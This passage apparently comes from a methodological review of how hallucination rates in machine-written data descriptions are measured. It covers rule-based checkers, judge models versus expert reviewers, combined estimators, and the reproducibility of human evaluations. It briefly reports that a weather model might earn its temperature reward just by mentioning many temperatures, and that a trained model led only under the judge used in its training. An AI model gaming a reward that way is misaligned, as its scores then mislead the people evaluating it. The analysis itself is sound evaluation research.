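| Laval University, program alone | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% |

The best automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, turned the data into simple true sentences, whereas the usual method turns the report into data. For each sentence in the report, it selected the true sentences closest in meaning, and a trained language model compared them and marked the errors. It found about three quarters of the wrong names and numbers but only half of the other wrong words.

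This entry missed 31% of the errors, and 24% of its marks were wrong. The figures imply that it made about 570 marks, close to the true total of 622, because these two faults nearly cancelled out. The total alone would therefore make the entry look very accurate. The Laval program on its own made about 940 marks, about 50% more than the true total.

No automatic entry found any context errors, such as the sentence that made Isaiah Thomas seem to play for the wrong team. The Charles entry could not have found any because it checked each sentence separately. The Laval annotator, working alone from the program's highlights, found three quarters of the context errors. Thomson and Reiter did not test the same person without the highlights, so the result does not show how much the program helped.

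Of the 622 errors, 84 were missed by every automatic entry. Only 27 of these were simple, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, including a claim that one team had outscored the other "28-28". In 14 cases, the sentence called a player the "only other" one to reach ten points or more. To check this, a program must determine who else reached ten and whether the report had already mentioned them. The remaining errors mostly required data from other games.

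Thomson and Reiter warn that errors like these could become a larger share of the total as systems make fewer simple ones. This matters for MACC, whose checker already removes obvious contradictions. The methods of 2021 are out of date, but the warning still applies to any checker tested only on the errors of weaker systems.

### Computing the claim

Chemistry suits automated fact-checking because a program can compute many properties of a molecule from its structure. Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, had three language models describe 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. Their program searches each description for claims about structure, such as "contains a hydroxyl group". It then uses RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, to check whether the molecule has that feature, and classes the claim as verified or hallucinated. It also lists features the description left out.

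A separate program scored the grammar. It gave a perfect 1.0 to one model's description that misidentified acetic acid as formaldehyde, and 0.81 to another's that identified the acid correctly. The models also got numbers wrong. TxGemma, a model built for drug research, often gave a value for a compound's logP, a logarithmic measure of how much more readily the compound dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Its average error was 2.56, equivalent to a factor of about 360. A reader could not detect such errors from the prose, but a program can instantly compute a value for comparison.

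Such a check is weakest at finding the claim. Cook and Masala acknowledge that if their program misreads a sentence, the mistake carries through to the verdict. To allow for variant spellings, the program accepts names of chemical groups that differ by up to three letters. "Amine" and "amide" are different groups whose names differ by one letter, so without a further safeguard the program could verify a false claim. Cook and Masala do not report having chemists review the verdicts, so nobody knows how often this happens.

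In weather, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026), in *AFDBench*, used much cruder checks. They trained a model to write forecast discussions in the style of the US National Weather Service, and a program scored each discussion for how faithfully it used the input forecast. The score is the average of three parts:

- the temperature, which earns full marks if any number in the text is within 3 °F of the input temperature, and half marks if one is within 10 °F
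- the wind, which earns marks if the correct direction appears
- the pressure, which earns marks if the text correctly identifies high or low pressure

The "any number" rule is very lenient. If the input temperature is 60 °F, a "60 percent chance of rain" gets full marks even if the text forecasts a high of 85. The score also covers only the three parts. If the station in the running example also recorded wind, this check would penalise the caption for omitting wind but not for the invented rain. The trained model scored 0.94 out of 1, which is reassuring about gross errors but does not mean that 94% of its statements were true.

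Singh and colleagues also measured how many of the two- and three-digit numbers in a forecaster's discussion appeared in the model's. The share was about 14% for every model, with or without training. The forecasters' discussions covered several days, but the models' input covered only one moment, so a model could match most of the numbers only by guessing. The measure also counts a number as a match when it describes a different quantity, such as a gust of 40 mph where the forecaster predicted a high of 40 °F.

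Yu and colleagues used a program more narrowly, to reject any weather report that a model submitted before retrieving both the current conditions and the forecast. This check rules out reports written entirely from memory, but a model can still describe the retrieved data wrongly.

### Judge models against people

Judge models can check claims that programs miss, but they differ greatly in strictness. Yu and colleagues had three judge models compare the same 2,955 weather reports with forecasters' reports.

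| Judge model | Claims labelled supported | Agreement with the experts' majority label (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 15% | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 28% | 0.43 |
| Gemma | 58% | 0.29 |

Each judge extracted its own claims, so the percentages in the middle column have different denominators. This can't fully explain why the percentages differ, because the judges also disagreed on the same 100 claims that the three meteorologists had labelled. On a scale from −1 (refuted) to +1 (supported), GPT-OSS's labels averaged 0.05, Mistral's 0.29 and Gemma's 0.57. Gemma accepted indirect evidence. For example, it treated a forecaster's mention of a cold front entering the northern Plains as support for a claim about a trough and a surface low there.

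GPT-OSS, the judge that Yu and colleagues used for training, had kappas of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.23 with the three meteorologists. The majority label of the three judges had a kappa of 0.42 with the majority label of the meteorologists. Mistral alone matched that, so voting did not improve on the best single judge. With only 100 claims, each kappa is uncertain by very roughly 0.17 either way, and the ranking of the three judges could be due to chance.

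A single judge can also be inconsistent. GPT-OSS refuted one report's statement that the Southeast would be largely dry, then supported a summary sentence that repeated the mistake in its last clause. Yu and colleagues ran each judge three times and averaged the scores, because repeated runs on identical reports could give different claims and labels even with the setting for random variation at zero.

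The judges were more consistent about which systems were better. Across 15 systems, the correlation between two judges' rankings ranged from 0.66 to 0.89, depending on the pair and the measure. Averaging over 197 reports per system removes much of the noise, and a judge's strictness applies to every system, so it affects the rankings less than the error rates. Judge models are therefore better suited to determining whether MACC beats GPT-4o than whether MACC's error rate is 4%. The ranking can still be wrong if a judge is more lenient with one system's style than another's.

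Kasner and colleagues compared judge models with online workers by checking individual marks. Seven of the researchers, without knowing who or what had made each mark, judged that 49.5% of the 216 marks made by six models were correct, compared with 45.3% of the workers' marks. The difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because half of the models' marks came from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles, while all the workers' marks came from descriptions of data. The researchers sampled equally from every category of error, so rare categories count for more than they would in ordinary use.

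The models made some mistakes that a meteorologist would be unlikely to make. They marked rounded values as misleading, and one model's output wrongly stated that the data contained no wind speeds. A few marks came with an explanation that the marked passage was correct. Detailed instructions might stop the models from marking rounded values, but probably not from misreading the data.

These results are for models from early 2025 or earlier. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested six similar or somewhat newer models on 500 artificial time series, using a program to supply the right answers.

 

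For each series, the program wrote one correct explanation, one with altered numbers and one that was wrong. A judge had to label each explanation as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

As judges, the models labelled 29% to 72% of the explanations correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. When they saw all three explanations together, they picked the best one 41% to 84% of the time. They wrote fully correct explanations only 13% to 38% of the time. Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models are much more reliable as judges than as writers. Part of the gap arises because guessing would be right a third of the time in the judging tasks but almost never in the writing task.

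The design of the texts also affects the scores. The program made the wrong explanations longer and more hedged than the correct ones, so a judge could sometimes spot them by style without looking at the numbers. But it altered each number by a random amount of up to 15%, so some "partly correct" explanations were almost exactly right, and a judge could understandably mistake them for correct ones.

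A newer model did much better on a different task. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to check two systems' explanations of their answers to questions about time series. One person labelled 240 of the numerical claims without seeing the model's labels or knowing which system made each claim. The two sets of labels matched on 95.8% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.92.

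Agreement was lower, at 89%, on whether the reasoning in 100 explanations was valid. In one explanation, a system correctly gave the ranges of two series as 14 and 7.29, then concluded that the second was larger. An extraction metric would mark both numbers correct, so a checker has to follow the argument to reject the explanation. Chen and colleagues had only one annotator, so they could not measure how often two people would agree.

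Their result is the best evidence here that a recent judge model can check plain numerical claims about as well as a person. It doesn't show that such a judge could measure an error rate as low as 3.8%, because only about half of the claims in that study were supported by the data. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of true claims, and its false alarms were independent, it would flag more than a fifth of error-free captions containing twelve claims each.

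### When the checker has already seen the text

An automatic score means less when a similar checker helped to produce the text. MACC's checker, for example, sends faulty captions back for rewriting. Suppose the writers make errors in 100 of 1,000 captions, the checker catches 80 and the writers correct them all. Twenty false captions remain, so the true rate is 2%. If the organisers then score the captions with the same checker, it will miss all 20 again and they will report a rate of zero. A different checker that also catches 80% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's, would find about 16 of the 20.

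Most real cases fall between these two. Two models trained on similar text may both associate fronts with rain, even if different companies built them. Zhang largely avoided this problem by using human experts for the final test.

Training a system on a judge's scores creates the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues used GPT-OSS's scores to reward their model, then had GPT-OSS, Gemma and Mistral score the results. They were right to add the other two judges, because the choice of judge changes which system has the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision (excluding neutral claims) with recall.

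| F1 score | GPT-OSS (used in training) | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' larger trained model | 0.312 | 0.736 | 0.615 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.297 | 0.801 | 0.660 |

The trained model beats GPT-5.6-Luna only under GPT-OSS, the judge used to train it, except on the broader rubric. There it leads under all three judges, by 0.09 under GPT-OSS and by 0.065 and 0.03 under the other two. Training raised the smaller model's F1 score by 67% under GPT-OSS, and by 24% and 60% under the two judges that had no part in training. But those two judges, Gemma and Mistral, used the same rubric and forecasters' reports as GPT-OSS, so their scores can't reveal a fault in either.

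The overlap between the training reward and the final score is closer in AFDBench. The temperature reward uses the same 3 °F and 10 °F limits as the final score, and the rewards for wind and pressure resemble the other two parts of the score. Singh and colleagues tested the model on two forecast offices left out of training. Their results show that the model had not simply memorised particular places, but they don't show that a high score means an accurate forecast. Singh and colleagues say that a model might earn the temperature reward by mentioning many temperatures, and that an evaluation by working forecasters would be the gold standard.

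### Whether experts are a fair yardstick

All these comparisons treat people as the standard, although people are unreliable too. The meteorologists in Yu and colleagues' study agreed with one another only weakly, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.31, so a judge that disagrees with one of them may be right. Kasner and colleagues found some support for this. Only about half of the text in the models' marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with anything the online workers had marked. The models had found real errors that the workers missed, and a study that measured only agreement would have counted those against the models.

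The objection is sound but limited, because a perfect judge should still agree with the experts noticeably better than they agree with one another. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and two experts each judge 75% of them correctly, making their mistakes independently. The experts would agree with each other on 62.5% of the claims, for a kappa of 0.25. A perfect judge would agree with each expert on 75%, for a kappa of 0.5.

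GPT-OSS agreed with the three meteorologists slightly less than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.22 compared with 0.25. Yu and colleagues describe the two levels of agreement as comparable, which is fair, but this suggests that GPT-OSS is about as error-prone as a single expert on this task. This is only a rough guide because the study used three labels instead of two and the experts may have made some of the same mistakes.

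Voting removes many of the experts' random mistakes, but an automated judge that is consistently too strict will overstate the hallucination rate however many captions it reads. Organisers who doubt their experts can't solve the problem by replacing them with a judge whose errors nobody has measured.

### Combining a judge with experts

Organisers can use a judge model on every text and experts on a random subset, then use the subset to correct the judge:

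estimate = judge's rate on all texts + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on the subset.

Suppose an automated judge flags 10% of 10,000 captions as hallucinated. Experts review a random sample of 400 and flag 4%, while the judge flags 11% of the same 400. The judge's rate on the sample is 7 points too high, so the estimated hallucination rate for all 10,000 captions is 10% + (4% − 11%), or 3%.

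The estimate uses the judge only to check whether the 400 captions the experts reviewed were typical of the whole collection. The judge flagged slightly more of the 400 than of the collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more than its share of bad captions. This is the only reason the estimate differs from the experts' 4%. If the judge had flagged 10% of both, the estimate would have been exactly 4%.

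Survey statisticians have long used this method, which they call a difference estimator. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues developed it into prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a model's predictions with a small set of trusted labels. Its confidence intervals are valid in large samples however poor the model is, but a poor model can make them wider.

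That is what happens in this example. Suppose the judge flagged all 16 of the captions that the experts flagged, plus 28 others.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 captions | 10.0% | ± 0.6 points |
| Experts alone, 400 captions | 4.0% | ± 1.9 points |
| Combined, judge at full weight | 3.0% | ± 2.5 points |
| Combined, judge at weight 0.36 | 3.6% | ± 1.6 points |

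The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. When the judge's labels get full weight, the combined estimate is less precise than the experts' own, because the judge's 28 extra flags add more noise than its labels for the other 9,600 captions remove.

The last row uses a refinement that Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic published later in 2023. It multiplies each of the judge's verdicts by a weight, which the organisers estimate from the subset. If the judge is useless, the weight is near zero and the result is the experts' rate. Here the best weight is 16/44, or 0.36, which is also the share of the judge's flags that the experts confirmed. The interval is as narrow as if experts had read about 590 captions instead of 400.

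A better judge would save much more work. Suppose it flagged 5% of all the captions, and its 20 flags in the subset included 15 of the 16 captions the experts flagged. The combined estimate at full weight would then be 4%, with an interval of ± 1.2 points. Experts working alone would need to read about 970 captions for an interval that narrow.

The experts must read a random subset of the captions, not just those the judge flagged, or they would never find the errors the judge missed. They should also assess the captions before seeing the judge's verdicts, to avoid anchoring.

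The combined estimate predicts what these experts would have said about all 10,000 captions, so it reproduces their mistakes. It also needs a separate subset for each system, because a judge that is 7 points too strict with MACC may be 2 points too lenient with GPT-4o.

The same applies to different kinds of weather. An automated judge could read all of the roughly ten million volatile captions in Zhang's collection, but the organisers would still need experts to read several hundred of them before trusting the hallucination rate it produced.

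## Whether a repeated study gives the same answer

A confidence interval accounts for how much the hallucination rate might have differed with another 400 weather records, but not with other reviewers. A second team has to give the same texts, data and instructions to new reviewers to find out how much the choice of reviewers affects the rate. The evaluation's reproducibility is how closely the two sets of results match. Agreement between reviewers within one study is weaker evidence of reproducibility, because they share the same organisers, training and software.

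A team that repeats a study can compare its scores, rankings or conclusions with the original ones. For Zhang's review, it could ask whether new meteorologists would also flag 3.8% of MACC's captions, whether the three systems would rank in the same order, and whether MACC would still be significantly better than the other two. The answers can differ, because a stricter panel might double every rate without changing the order.

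### Measuring the match

Researchers who repeat a study usually declare it a success or a failure by their own criteria, which makes their verdicts hard to compare. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, proposes a standard set of measures instead. For single scores, it uses a coefficient of variation that Belz and colleagues had used in earlier work:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/4*n*) × *s*/*m*.

Here *n* is the number of studies, *m* is the mean of their scores, and *s* is the standard deviation, enlarged slightly because small samples tend to understate it. CV* is zero when the scores are identical. With two studies, it is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their mean.

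Suppose a second panel read the same captions as Zhang's experts and flagged two percentage points more for every system.

| System | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACC | 3.8% | 5.8% | 42 |
| Claude-4.5 | 18.2% | 20.2% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 26.5% | 8 |

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, rate reproducibility as good when CV* is up to about 10, medium from 10 to 30 and poor above that. By this scale, reproducibility would be poor for MACC's rate and good for GPT-4o's, although both rates changed by the same amount. CV* also depends on whether researchers count failures or successes. The share of MACC's captions without a contradiction would fall from 96.2% to 94.2%, which gives a CV* of only 2. CV* is almost certain to be high when researchers count rare errors, so readers should look at the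 scores too.

QRA++ adds correlations for sets of scores, and kappa or alpha for labels. For findings, it adds the proportion of system pairs that stay in the same order, which is three out of three in this example. It also lists properties of an experiment that researchers should compare, such as the number and expertise of the evaluators, because results are expected to match more closely when more of these properties are the same.

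### Two laboratories repeat a count of false facts

The closest test for descriptions of data comes from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat published human evaluations. Two laboratories repeated Ratish Puduppully and Mirella Lapata's 2021 study of Macro, a system that writes basketball summaries from tables of statistics. Belz and Thomson (2023) compare the results in *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*.

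The study covered 20 games and five sources of text: Macro, two other neural systems (ED+CC and RBF-2020), a program that fills in templates, and people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw four sentences from a summary beside the game's statistics. For each sentence, they counted how many facts the statistics supported and how many the statistics contradicted, ignoring any the statistics did not cover. Three workers read each sentence.

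*Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility* (Watson and Gkatzia, 2023) reports the repeat at Edinburgh Napier University. *Some lessons learned reproducing human evaluation of a data-to-text system* (González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and Bugarín-Diz, 2023) reports the one at the University of Santiago de Compostela. Both teams used the original sentences and questionnaire. The table gives the average number of facts per sentence.

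| Writer | Supported: original | Edinburgh | Santiago | Contradicted: original | Edinburgh | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.63 | 4.00 | 3.36 | 0.07 | 1.53 | 0.66 |
| Templates | 7.57 | 6.32 | 6.27 | 0.08 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| ED+CC | 3.92 | 5.10 | 4.42 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| RBF-2020 | 5.08 | 4.95 | 4.31 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 1.22 |
| Macro | 4.00 | 4.55 | 4.08 | 0.27 | 1.53 | 0.55 |

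The counts of supported facts changed little, with an average CV* of 12. The counts of contradicted facts had an average CV* of 85, and the count for human-written text was about 20 times as high in Edinburgh as in the original study. Yet the ranking of writers by contradicted facts stayed similar. Of the ten possible pairs of writers, nine kept their order in Edinburgh and eight in Santiago. In the ranking by supported facts, eight pairs kept their order in each city.

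The repeat studies confirmed only some of the original conclusions. Puduppully and Lapata had found that Macro contradicted its data significantly less often than ED+CC and RBF-2020. The Santiago study confirmed this only for ED+CC, and the Edinburgh study confirmed it for neither. All three studies found significantly more supported facts in the template text than in Macro's.

The two laboratories also drew different conclusions from fairly similar results. Watson and Gkatzia, in Edinburgh, conclude that the evaluation is not reproducible because the results lost statistical significance, while González-Corbelle and colleagues, in Santiago, see a tendency broadly similar to the original. In the ranking of contradicted facts, though, Edinburgh's repeat was slightly closer to the original than Santiago's.

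### Why the counts of false facts rose

The template program's output can be used to check the workers' accuracy, because the program essentially copies figures from the table into fixed sentences and should almost never contradict the data. The Edinburgh workers nevertheless reported 1.36 contradicted facts per sentence, most of which must have been false alarms. Their count for human-written text is just as hard to believe. Thomson and colleagues' careful annotators found 1.58 errors, excluding uncheckable statements, in an entire human-written report, while the Edinburgh workers reported nearly that many per sentence.

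Belz and Thomson suggest that counts of contradicted facts are less stable because such facts are rarer. They say supported facts are 20 to 30 times as common, although their table gives a ratio of about 12 in the original study and 3 to 4 in the repeats. Rarity could make the counts vary, but chance alone would probably have lowered some of them, and all ten rose. Belz and Thomson also note that people disagree about what counts as a numerical fact, but this should have affected the supported counts too, and those changed only slightly.

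Careless work seems a better explanation. Agreement on contradicted facts (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.42 in the original study, which also covered baseball, but 0.12 in Edinburgh and 0.22 in Santiago. For supported facts in Edinburgh it was −0.12, worse than chance. Like the original study, both laboratories admitted workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks. An experienced worker wrote to the Santiago team recommending 10,000, and the team suspects that the old threshold no longer selects good workers. The attention check was also weak. It rejected people who reported about 20 facts or more in one sentence, so a worker who entered "four supported, one contradicted" every time would have passed.

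Watson and Gkatzia then gave the task to 17 unpaid colleagues and students. Alpha rose to 0.65 for supported facts and 0.56 for contradicted facts, and nobody failed the attention check. In the basketball texts, these local evaluators reported only 0.06 contradicted facts per sentence for human writers and 0.25 for templates. Those low counts are better evidence of careful checking than the agreement, since people can agree on a wrong answer. The sample had only two basketball summaries per writer, too few to rank the systems.

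Even these evaluators struggled with the instructions. The original study assumed that workers needed no knowledge of the sport, but many of the local evaluators disagreed and had to look up phrases. Some were unsure what counted as a "fact".

### Three rounds by the same annotators

Results are much steadier when the annotators stay the same. In *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, Thomson and Reiter (2022) compared three rounds of annotation under their 2020 protocol. The same three annotators marked 21 basketball summaries in July 2020, another 39 in January 2021 and 30 more that March. The summaries averaged 19.6, 20.6 and 20.7 errors in the three rounds, with a CV* of only 3.6.

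The averages for single systems varied more.

| System | July 2020 | January 2021 | March 2021 | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional copy | 21.6 | 25.5 | 26.6 | 13 |
| Document plan | 21.9 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 13 |
| Hierarchical encoder | 15.4 | 18.4 | 16.7 | 11 |

The document-plan system came last in July, first in January and second in March. The most likely reason is that each round included only 7 to 13 summaries per system. The systems also described different games, and a few summaries contained 50 or more errors.

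CV* varied more with the type of error. It was 13 for wrong numbers, 21 for wrong names, 63 for context errors and 86 for uncheckable statements. The number of uncheckable statements rose from 0.19 to 1.27 per summary over the three rounds. Thomson and Reiter clarified the instructions for that category over the same period, which may explain part of the rise.

These figures are evidence that one trained team can apply the protocol consistently. They can't show that another team would find 20 errors per summary, because the same annotators, with the same habits, worked on every round, and the same researchers merged their marks. Thomson and Reiter suggest repeating the rounds with different annotators, or asking other people to verify each reported error.

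The rounds also cast some doubt on the original fact counts. The conditional-copy system, which Puduppully and Lapata called ED+CC, made 22 to 27 errors in about 300 words. That is roughly 1.4 to 1.8 errors per 20-word sentence, but the original workers reported only 0.91. The comparison is rough, because Thomson and Reiter's annotators also marked errors that could not be found by checking the game's statistics. Still, the original workers may have missed many errors, in which case a repeat that matched their counts would also have missed many.

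### The 2025 repeats

ReproNLP is a series of shared tasks in which laboratories repeat human evaluations. The 2025 edition had eight repeats of six experiments.

| What people judged | CV* | System pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 4 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 26 | 3 of 3 |
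| Whether rewritten sentences kept the meaning | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 34 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 59 | 1 of 3 |

The experiment most like a hallucination check reproduced worst. In the original, two people looked for factual errors in three systems' definitions of scientific terms. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) repeated it with two new people, who each rated 300 definitions. If only errors that both people saw are counted, the systems' error rates were 16%, 33% and 67% in the original. In the repeat they were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems had almost disappeared. When one person's flag was enough, all three systems had an error rate of 78%.

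Belz and colleagues gave the same task to judge models, which found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions. They take this as a sign that the original study was more accurate, but stress that the repeat may have been rigorous and its two reviewers unusual. The inference is reasonable but weak, because judge models can make the same mistakes. With two reviewers per study, one unusual reviewer can greatly change a study's result.

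Across the shared tasks of 2023 to 2025, repeated studies agreed more closely when more people took part and when they had only two or three possible answers. Comparing systems directly gave an average CV* of 16, against 23 for rating each text separately. The two worst results by far, 85 and 150, came from asking people to count contradicted facts and redundancies. These are loose patterns in 26 sets of results, and the experiments differed in many ways at once. The values for counting may also be high partly because CV* is high for anything rare.

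These patterns favor having several experts mark whether each caption contains a hallucination, rather than count its errors. Asking experts which of two captions is better would probably give even more consistent results, but it can only rank systems, so it can't produce a hallucination rate.

### Missing details

Nobody can repeat a study without knowing what its reviewers did. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers that used people to judge long machine-written texts, all from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. They looked for 20 details that a human evaluation could report. The median paper reported 7 and none reported all 20, although the researchers expected most studies to need 15 or 16.

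| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged | 98% |
| Number of texts | 85% |
| Number of reviewers | 77% |
| Instructions to reviewers | 52% |
| Agreement | 46% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | 30% |
| Picture or code of the interface | 28% |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% |
| Number of texts used to calculate agreement | 17% |
| Criteria for admitting reviewers | 14% |
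| Standard error, standard deviation or interval | 10% |
| Filtering of the verdicts | 6% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however brief, so useful reporting is probably rarer than these figures suggest. But some of the gaps are harmless. A study that filtered out no verdicts has no filtering to report, and the coding doesn't distinguish such studies from those that filtered verdicts without reporting it.

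The task was also hard for the contributors. After three weeks of training, they agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions (kappa = 0.51). A sample paragraph elsewhere in the paper, meant to show how briefly a study can report its methods, gives 73% and 0.54 for the same kind of question.

Small omissions can make a repeat impossible. Belz and Thomson describe a study of dialogue summaries in which three people rated the same ten dialogues and the researchers kept only the scores of the "most experienced" one, without explaining what kind of experience they meant. Both repeating teams had to try several versions, and the ranking of the systems depended on whose scores they kept. In a study of synthetic speech, Belz and Thomson swapped the labels of two systems, which lowered CV* from 41 to 15 and made the repeats match the original far better. Somebody had probably mixed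 up the audio files, but nobody could be certain which scores belonged to which system.

### What a blind review should publish

The 20 details include nothing about blinding, and nothing about whether reviewers saw the source data. A blind expert review of data descriptions therefore needs a list of its own, and Zhang's account omits much of it. To let others repeat the review, the organisers should publish:

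1. The source data for every record in the sample, how they drew the sample, and how many records came from each class, such as steady or volatile weather.
2. Every description exactly as reviewers saw it, labelled with its system, the model's version and the prompt, and whether anyone had checked or edited it beforehand.
3. The full instructions, including the definition of a hallucination, the unit of the rate, the treatment of unsupported claims and rounding, and the meaning of each point on a scale.
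4. The screen or form that reviewers used, showing whether the data appeared as numbers or a chart and how many descriptions appeared together.
5. The number of reviewers, their qualifications, training and pay, and any part they had played in building the system.
6. What the organisers hid from reviewers, and the result of any test of whether reviewers could recognise the systems.
7. Which reviewer read which descriptions, and in what order.
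8. The planted errors and other checks, the passing mark, and the verdicts of anyone they excluded.
9. Every separate verdict, recorded before any discussion, with a code in place of the reviewer's name.
10. The rule for combining verdicts, and the program that turned them into the published figures.

Most of this fits in a single spreadsheet with one row per verdict, which comes to 3,600 rows for 1,200 captions and three reviewers. Readers could use it to work out the unit of the rate, the agreement for each system, the confidence intervals and the number of records that two systems both got wrong, even if the paper reported none of them. A second laboratory could then give the same captions to new meteorologists without guessing at anything.
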